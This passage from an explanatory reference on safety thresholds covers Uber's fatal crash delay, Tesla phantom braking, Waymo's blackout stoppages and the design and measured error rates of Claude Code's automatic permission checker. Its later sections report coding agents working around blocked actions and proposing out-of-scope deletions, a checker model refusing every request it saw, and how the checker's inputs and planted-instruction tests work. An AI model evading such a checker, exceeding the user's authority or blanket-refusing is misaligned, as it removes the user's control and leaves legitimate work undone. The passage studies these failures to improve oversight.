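Uber called the delay "action suppression". According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it applied in emergencies, which Uber defined by two limits. One was a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car's brakes could achieve on that road. The other was a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed, where jerk is how quickly the braking builds up. If avoiding a collision required the car to exceed either limit, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path.

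Uber told the investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The worry was legitimate because a car that brakes hard on an open road may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before Tempe, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though the test cars may have slowed for good reasons.

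The software's response after the delay is harder to defend. If it could still avoid the collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it only sounded the alert and slowed gradually, and it never braked hard to soften an impact. But if a collision was already too close to avoid within the limits, waiting a second made it harder to avoid. In Tempe, stopping in time required a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared when the delay began and about 47 when it ended, five times what the brakes could achieve. The software could therefore brake hard after the delay only if the danger had eased during it, for instance because the person had moved out of the way.

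Uber relied on the operator to deal with the rest, but the software gave her no alert when the delay began. She had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

Plant engineers use an automatic stop for the most urgent cases. Uber instead relied on the operator to respond to emergencies that needed the hardest braking, which usually leave the least time to react.

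### One second out of 1.2

Action suppression is a delay timer like those on plant alarms. The petrol tank's timer used 30 seconds of the 30 minutes available before the shutoff, or under 2%. Uber's timer used one second of the 1.2 available, or 83%. The defibrillator trial used the shortest delays for the most urgent rhythms, whereas Uber's delay applied only to emergencies.

Judging by the speeds in its records, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began, and it covered nearly 19 of those metres before the delay ended. The table gives rough calculations of how fast the car would have been going when it reached her if it had responded differently.

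| Response | Speed on reaching her |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Full braking after the delay | About 59 km/h |
| No delay, with Uber's limits on braking and jerk | 50 to 55 km/h |
| No delay, with the jerk limit raised to 20 | About 40 km/h |
| No delay, with full braking at once | Stops about a metre short |

No real car could achieve the result in the last row, because brakes take time to reach full force. Removing the delay alone would have helped only modestly (third row), because with a jerk limit of 5 the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking and had only 1.2. The delay and the jerk limit both kept the car from braking violently, and Uber would have had to change both to make a large difference. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 and allowed the car to brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision.

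### What went wrong before the delay

If the software had correctly predicted the woman's path 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 74 metres away, the car could have stopped with a deceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared. That is well within Uber's limits, so the delay would never have started.

The software failed to predict the pedestrian's path because each time it reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and discarded her previous positions. Those positions would have shown her moving steadily across the road. Without them, the software treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. A delay timer that restarts after one normal reading has a similar weakness, because it discards the time already counted.

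The software also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk unless it had consistently identified them as pedestrians, which it never did with this woman. Uber should have expected such crossings, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally met pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block.

Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking in self-driving mode because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system on 20 variations of the woman's path. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 16 km/h. The simulated car began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software had detected the emergency. The simulation assumed ideal sensors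 and a steady walking pace, so the real system might have done worse. Still, the results suggest that even at that point, braking hard immediately could have saved her.

Uber's management had also weakened the human backup by cutting the number of operators per car from two to one about five months before the crash. Supervisors rarely watched recordings from the cameras facing the operators. This operator spent about a third of her driving time that evening looking down. The NTSB connects her behaviour with automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. This differs from alarm fatigue, in which too many alarms can make people stop responding.

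The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. They listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes. They also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross where she did, possibly because of drugs in her system. They accepted that a brief delay can be technically reasonable in a system under development. But they objected that Uber combined the delay with a policy of not braking when a crash was unavoidable, and did not have enough other protection.

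Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's emergency braking switched on and its own radar moved to another frequency. Its software now kept an object's previous positions when the object's label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. Removing a one-second delay can't account for a three-second gain, so most of the improvement came from better information.

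Uber also told the NTSB that false hard braking had not increased without the delay. This is weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary, because the cars were driving a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h and Uber had changed much else at the same time.

### Production cars that brake for no reason

The opposite error can leave a robotaxi blocking a street, or make an ordinary car brake sharply on an empty motorway. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, opened an investigation into "phantom braking" in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars.

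The regulator closed the case in June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. The case covered 695,000 cars by then. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents but no crashes or injuries. Drivers typically reported that the car lost 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead of it. Many described sunny days with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

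The false braking arose in Tesla's adaptive cruise control and driver-assistance features, which are separate from its emergency braking. Some of the data was consistent with a link to Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, which is plausible because a second type of sensor can show that a shadow is not an obstacle. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and complaints fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Complaints also rose with news coverage, so they are a poor measure of how often the cars braked falsely.

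NHTSA closed the case because it found little evidence of danger, but it did not rule out a defect. The absence of crashes among so many incidents suggests that moderate false braking is much less dangerous than a missed pedestrian, though a full emergency stop on a busy road could be more dangerous than moderate braking.

### A federal limit on false braking

In 2024 the regulator issued a rule, FMVSS 127, that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks and tests it for both missed and false stops. The current text is in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. A car must brake in time to avoid hitting dummy vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests. It must also pass two tests in which there is nothing to avoid.

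In the first false-braking test, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those used to cover roadworks. The plate is 2.4 metres wide and 25 millimetres thick. In the second, the car drives at the same speed between two vehicles parked 4.5 metres apart. Testers run both tests with and without the driver braking. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) or more to the peak deceleration that the driver's braking alone would produce. Braking at 0.25 g slows a car by about 9 km/h each second, so a car can pass with a noticeable false slowdown but not a violent one. A Tesla that lost 24 km/h in two seconds, the middle of the range drivers reported, was decelerating at about 0.34 g.

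These tests check for two known causes of false braking, but they don't measure how often a car brakes falsely in traffic. A car could pass both and still brake at shadows. A car that braked wrongly at one steel plate in 100 would pass a single run 99% of the time. Unlike the process-industry standard for shutdown systems, the rule doesn't require a maximum rate of false stops.

The rule also bars carmakers from providing a general off switch, with exceptions for police vehicles and for some modes such as towing. This prevents the kind of bypassing that German insurers found on factory machines, but drivers must put up with any false braking.

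Some of the collision tests include a driver who brakes about one second after the car's warning. If Uber's operator had received an alert when the delay began and reacted that quickly, she would have braked 0.2 seconds before impact, so that alert would not have made up for holding back the brakes.

Carmakers have opposed the rule from the start. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked for changes in 2024, but the regulator made small corrections and denied the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The group's president predicted that the rule would endlessly frustrate drivers, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The group went to court in January 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

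On 24 November 2026 the regulator proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date stands unless the regulator adopts the proposal. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

NHTSA's main reason for the extension is missed hazards. In its preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. NHTSA also asks for data on false braking and its dangers in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The two problems are connected because a car needs about four times the distance to stop from 80 km/h as from 40, so at the higher speed it has to start braking while the hazard is farther away and harder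 to identify.

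## Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, driverless taxis operated by Waymo stopped at dark traffic lights in San Francisco and waited for a person to confirm that they could go. Waymo could not answer all the requests quickly, and some of the waiting cars blocked streets. A car that brakes for a shadow does not need this confirmation and can speed up again as soon as its software detects the mistake.

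A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo builds its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In some cases, though, the software first sends a confirmation request to remote staff, who advise the car but do not steer it. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission that the car waits at the intersection until somebody replies, usually promptly.

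The timeline below combines Waymo's filing, the city's filing (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026), and the power company's start time for the outage, as reported by Smart Cities Dive.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 1:09 | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 | The first fire crew at the burning substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic, and firefighters have to move it |
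| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:14 | The city dispatches an ambulance, and a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine's route, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | Reports of stuck cars reach their peak |

### Three accounts of the evening

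Waymo counted 829 cars in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo points out that some of the long stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, the cars crossed dark signals more than 5,000 times without a long stop, so the four-way-stop rule worked most of the time.

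The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of these, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one bus or tram lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city warns that its records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unreported.

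Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that experts initially suspected the cars had lost their cellular connection to remote staff. Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests. That explanation fits the delays that evening, but the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge in requests.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo program manager for incident response said the company delayed the suspension and let trips in progress continue because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But Waymo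 could have stopped accepting new trips earlier, and each new trip sent another car past dark signals.

### One cause, hundreds of requests

Plant engineers would recognize the surge in help requests during the blackout as an alarm flood with a single cause. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That is enough if the cars need help at different times, but in a blackout hundreds need it at once.

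Waymo described the surge without giving numbers, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a fleet sends 10 requests a minute on a normal day. Ten reviewers who take 30 seconds per request can clear 20 a minute, twice the normal load. If the requests are independent, about 300 will arrive in half an hour, with a standard deviation of about 17. The reviewers can handle 600 in that time, so chance alone will practically never overload them.

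In a blackout, requests arrive at 40 a minute. The reviewers still clear 20, so the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 requests are waiting. In general:

queue after t minutes = (arrivals per minute − requests cleared per minute) × t

wait for a new request = queue / requests cleared per minute

A car that joins the queue at that point waits 30 minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give. If arrivals then drop back to 10 a minute, the queue shrinks by 10 a minute and takes another hour to clear. This may partly explain why reports of stuck cars peaked after Waymo had suspended service, although heavy traffic also slowed the cars' return to their depots.

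The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a car that is already waiting sends no new ones. If 800 cars each send a request after every 20 minutes of driving, the queue levels off when about 400 cars, half the fleet, are stopped at intersections. The other 400 generate 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the reviewers can clear.

The long wait also raises the right halt threshold. On a normal day, a needless request delays the car by about half a minute. If driving into a real hazard is 3,000 times as bad as that delay, the cost rule has the car request help whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds about 0.03%. A 30-minute wait makes a needless request about 60 times as bad, which raises the threshold to about 2%. A setting that suits a single car can therefore be far too cautious for a fleet that shares one group of reviewers. A car at an intersection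 also has no information about the length of the queue unless the company's software supplies it.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it was first deploying its cars, and that they worked during smaller outages. It is now revising them to match the size of its fleet.

Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam might have required freeing particular cars first. A system that treats each car as independent could easily answer their requests in the wrong order. Writing before Waymo had explained the delays, Smith also suspected that the company was sorting requests poorly, a problem he had seen elsewhere in the industry. Better sorting would not let ten reviewers clear more than 20 requests a minute, but it could move a request from a car in front of an ambulance to the head of the queue.

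### Waymo's changes and the alarm engineer's tools

Alarm engineers would try to reduce the number of requests before adding staff. In the example, 20 reviewers could keep up with the requests during the blackout, but they would be idle three quarters of the time on a normal day.

Alarm systems can suppress alarms that the state of the plant already explains, such as those from coal mills that operators in Shandong had switched off on purpose. Waymo's main fix applies the same idea. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars treat dark signals there as expected. Waymo's product director said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

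Another tool is to group alarms that share a cause, so that a person deals with the cause once. Waymo's fix also does some of this, because marking one region replaces hundreds of separate answers. The company has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in dark-signal requests, which should help staff notice a common cause before the queue gets long.

Both tools work only if the requests really are alike. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car there would have been wrong to treat the signal as a four-way stop. A car that no longer asks for confirmation has to recognize the officer by itself. To judge whether the change is worth that risk, Waymo would need to know how often a confirmation had prevented a mistake.

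The third tool is a stated default for when nobody replies. Waymo already has one for most requests. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), the company says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. The dark-signal requests did so much damage because their default was to keep waiting. A time limit would have contained the damage. For example, after a minute without an answer, the car could treat the intersection as a four-way stop and cross if its sensors showed a clear gap, or otherwise look for a place to pull over. Waymo's announced changes mainly reduce the number of requests, which helps less when replies fail for another reason, such as a broken phone network.

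### When stopping is the hazard

When a plant trips, its equipment usually ends up in a state that engineers have already judged safe, such as a petrol tank with its inlet valve closed. For a car, the safety of stopping depends on where it stops and what is around it. When a self-driving car cannot finish a journey, it should reach a stable state that the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Smith wants the standard definition to include a minimum level of safety. He says that a car which simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation.

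Moving to the roadside can be worse than staying put. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres. Cruise said in its recall notice that November that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. The company lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

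Legged robots have a simpler version of the same problem, because they need motor power to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts the power at once, the robot may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Boston Dynamics' developer documentation for its four-legged robot Spot therefore describes two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts motor power immediately, and the other first prepares the robot to lose power.

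The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while many of the cars in the blackout should have moved on, so a designer has to choose the stopping action along with the threshold. The Cruise car moved because its software had misclassified what had just happened.

### Fleet-wide stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, some of them on elevated highways. Some passengers could not leave for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop in place, and that other vehicles then rear-ended several of them. Police reported no injuries. Baidu had still not published the cause when the service partly resumed in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

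If the reported cause is right, suppressing requests would not have helped, because the cars could not reach anyone. They needed a better default for when they lose contact. A draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed in June, requires the car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. China suspended new robotaxi approvals after the stoppage and resumed them in July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

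California adopted new rules in April, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and, when local officials close off an emergency area, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. They must also report immobilized cars. The department can limit fleet size, which makes sense because the number of simultaneous requests grows with the number of cars on the road. San Francisco had also asked for emergency plans that companies would test in joint exercises with the city.

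Waymo's cars have caused at least two more jams in San Francisco since then. Neither involved dark signals, so a blackout marker would not have helped. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic and some ran out of battery, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several robotaxis held up traffic on 18 November because they could not get through flooded streets. Having fewer cars on the road limits a jam whatever its cause, and Waymo does seem to have prepared better for the flood. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company says it tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m.

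Waymo's cars also miss hazards. California barred Waymo from freeways starting 11 November after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, including three that entered a closed section of Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). If Waymo made its cars ask for help at every unusual road layout, the next storm or earthquake could overload its remote staff again. Teaching the cars to recognize a closed lane would reduce the missed hazards without adding requests for help.

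## Claude Code's move from approval prompts to an automatic checker

Thousands of Waymo cars share a few remote staff, so requests for help can queue when traffic signals go dark. A coding agent's user is usually at the screen and can answer a request in seconds, so no queue builds up. But the same person may answer hundreds of requests a day, and the later answers may have very little value. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before almost every change. In August 2026, Anthropic made a second language model the default reviewer on most plans and published its reasons.

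### Prompts that users nearly always approved

Claude Code originally needed the user's approval for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users couldn't start a large task and walk away, because the agent would soon stop and wait.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts. Yet they rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, which is close to the share of German factory machines on which workers had tampered with the guards. About half of command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language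 such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless. The figure for plans suggests that users do object when they have something to judge, but they may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous.

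*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing an agent's actions wears users down, because they have to pursue their own goal while judging steps that arrive faster than anyone can review them. The paper also cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do. A user who has approved a good plan may therefore not notice a command that departs from it, so reviewing plans carefully does not replace checking commands.

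### How the checker decides

Anthropic calls the new arrangement auto mode. According to its *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode first applies any rules that the user or their company has written. It then lets the agent read files, and edit most files inside the project, without a check. Everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the permission checker, a separate language model that approves or blocks the action in the user's place.

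The checker reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains that this stops the agent from arguing the checker into a bad decision and keeps hostile text in a file or web page from influencing it directly. But the checker also loses useful evidence. If the agent looks up a list of running jobs and cancels number 4127, the checker gets the number without the list that shows whose job it is.

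The checker works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons before deciding. The table shows the first published error rates, from March 2026. Anthropic has since changed both the model and the rules.

| | Harmless actions halted (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
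|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The checker halts an action only if both stages flag it. This two-out-of-two voting has the usual effect of fewer false stops and more misses. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the first stage alone would make about 85 false stops per 1,000 actions, with a precision of about 1%. Both stages together would make four, with a precision of about 17%. The miss rate is much less certain than the false-stop rate because it is based on only 52 cases, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

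In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Users can lift some of the checker's blocks by asking for the specific action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, the command that overwrites shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is a hard denial, which no request can lift, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The checker also enforces limits that users set in conversation, such as "don't push". It may lose such a limit when the software shortens a long conversation, so a limit that must hold belongs in a written rule.

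### What happens after a block

When the checker blocks a step, the session normally continues, and the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. A false stop therefore leads to a retry instead of interrupting a person, so C_false is small and the cost rule gives a lower threshold than an approval prompt would need.

The weakness of this approach is that an agent may try to work around the block instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from testing and everyday work in which Claude, the language model behind the agent, often did this.

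Claude Code therefore pauses auto mode and returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If false stops were independent and occurred at the March rate of 0.4%, any three consecutive actions would all be falsely blocked about once in 16 million times, so a fallback usually has a specific cause. Anthropic says that the checker usually lacks information about the company's systems, in which case it keeps making the same mistake. The other possibility is that the agent keeps trying after being blocked.

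An unattended run has no user to prompt. In the March design, the software ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to the later documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. This more lenient default is questionable, because an unattended agent that keeps attempting blocked actions is one of the cases the limit was meant to catch.

Anthropic offered auto mode as a preview in March and made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283 unless a setting overrides this.

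### One dangerous command for 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the August change is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers it hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

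The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A tester who reviewed everything the checker had allowed would have caught 6 of its 116 misses, raising the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the checker's, they would have caught about 16. So the commands the checker missed were also harder than average for people to catch, which is the same common-cause problem as with the plant sensors.

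Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's refusal rate stayed level. This looks like the alarm fatigue measured in hospitals. But fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the failures, because testers let through five in six dangerous commands even early on. These figures suggest that if the agent asked far less often, reviewers would catch more dangerous commands but still miss most of them.

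The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers do, because the code was not theirs and a mistake wouldn't hurt them. People who had already answered 50 prompts may also have clicked quickly from the start. Each person saw one planted command, and the planted commands were plainly dangerous, which probably suits a checker that looks for dangerous commands. Anthropic gives no false-stop rate for the experiment, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also commissioned the study of its own product. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

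Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But Willison points out that the checker still let 11% of the commands through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, especially on planted instructions meant to take over an agent. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which reduces C_miss itself and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement in the moment.

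### Real sessions and planted attacks

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use. A language model graded each session on two scales: how severe any harm was, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

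This comparison covers people working on their own projects, which the experiment could not. But users chose their mode, and those who chose manual approval may have done riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often, the same percentages would mean slightly more harm per session in auto mode than under manual approval.

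Two outside companies tested the checker against attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's models in auto mode with planted instructions, and none succeeded. That result is weak evidence about the checker, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the checks switched off.

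### Routine commands on the wrong files

A command can also be wrong because of whose property it affects. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, test for this with AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks that involve cancelling jobs, restarting services, and clearing out stored files and old code branches. In each task, the user's aim is clear but the request leaves something out, such as exactly which files the agent may delete.

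On these tasks, Claude Code let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because some actions never reached the checker. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 37% were file edits inside the project, which skip it. Among the 160 actions that the checker reviewed, it missed 70% of those that exceeded the user's authority and halted 32% of those that were authorized. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the different workload and do not see a contradiction.

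Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, extended the test in November to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. They counted an action as out of scope if it affected anything beyond what the benchmark's answer allowed.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorized actions halted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) |
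| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) |

The three checkers could barely distinguish out-of-scope actions from authorized ones. Codex's checker halted 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorized ones, which is slightly worse than halting 10% of all actions at random. The difference between the two halt rates was not statistically significant for any of the checkers.

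Agents proposed out-of-scope actions more often when requests were vaguer. When users named the exact target, Claude Code and Codex never proposed such an action, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. The rates were 34% to 63% when users gave only a range of ticket numbers.

### A stronger checker that only refused more

Of the three tools, only Claude Code had fewer misses with a stronger model. Yang and colleagues sent the same recorded actions to a stronger model from each company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, which looks like a large improvement.

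The stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had refused to answer all 197 of the requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false stops rose from 23 to 134. The new checker had in effect moved the threshold far towards halting without getting any better at separating good actions from bad, so it looked like an improvement only when judged by the miss rate alone.

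The checkers lacked information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include this limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

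Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment belonging to a given person and a given piece of software. They ran the same checkers on the same actions again.

| Agent | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Halted in error, original request | Halted in error, scope stated |
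|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The rates for the original requests differ from the earlier ones because a checker doesn't always give the same verdict twice. Claude Code's missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.)

Changing the threshold could not have reduced both errors like this. Stating the scope also made the output of earlier commands useful to the checkers. In the same test run on nine models, checkers given the original requests missed 58% of out-of-scope actions, and adding the output didn't help. With the scope stated, they missed 9%, and adding the output reduced that to 2%. The output helped most with cancelled jobs, where the command identifies the job only by number. Hiding command output from Claude Code's checker therefore makes it measurably more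 likely to miss out-of-scope actions, which Anthropic accepts in order to keep hostile text out.

Codex's checker also approved 16 of the 30 actions that it identified as having little authorization and rated as medium risk, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible, though the people affected might disagree.

Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. But Yang and colleagues wrote the scope statements from the benchmark's answers, so the statements were always complete and correct. Real users will forget things, and nobody has tested what happens when a statement is incomplete or wrong.

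### How 89% and 54% can both be right

Anthropic's experiment used obviously dangerous commands, many of which a checker can recognize with little information about the user. In AmPermBench, the right and wrong commands may differ only in who owns a file, and the checker had no rule about ownership.

The example monitor at the start of this reference had two bell curves of scores 3.6 standard deviations apart. By the same measure, the separation for Claude Code's checker is about 0.2 on the original AmPermBench requests and about 3.5 when the scope is stated. Combining its 89% catch rate from the experiment with the 0.4% false-stop rate from March gives about 3.9, though those two figures come from different data. The same checker can therefore be good or nearly useless, depending on whether anyone has told it what the user may change.

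The experiment also doesn't show that people would be worse than the checker at catching mistakes like those in AmPermBench. Its testers worked on unfamiliar code, while a developer at work often knows which files belong to a colleague. The user may therefore judge these actions better than the checker, provided they read the prompt.

### An entry for deleting stored files

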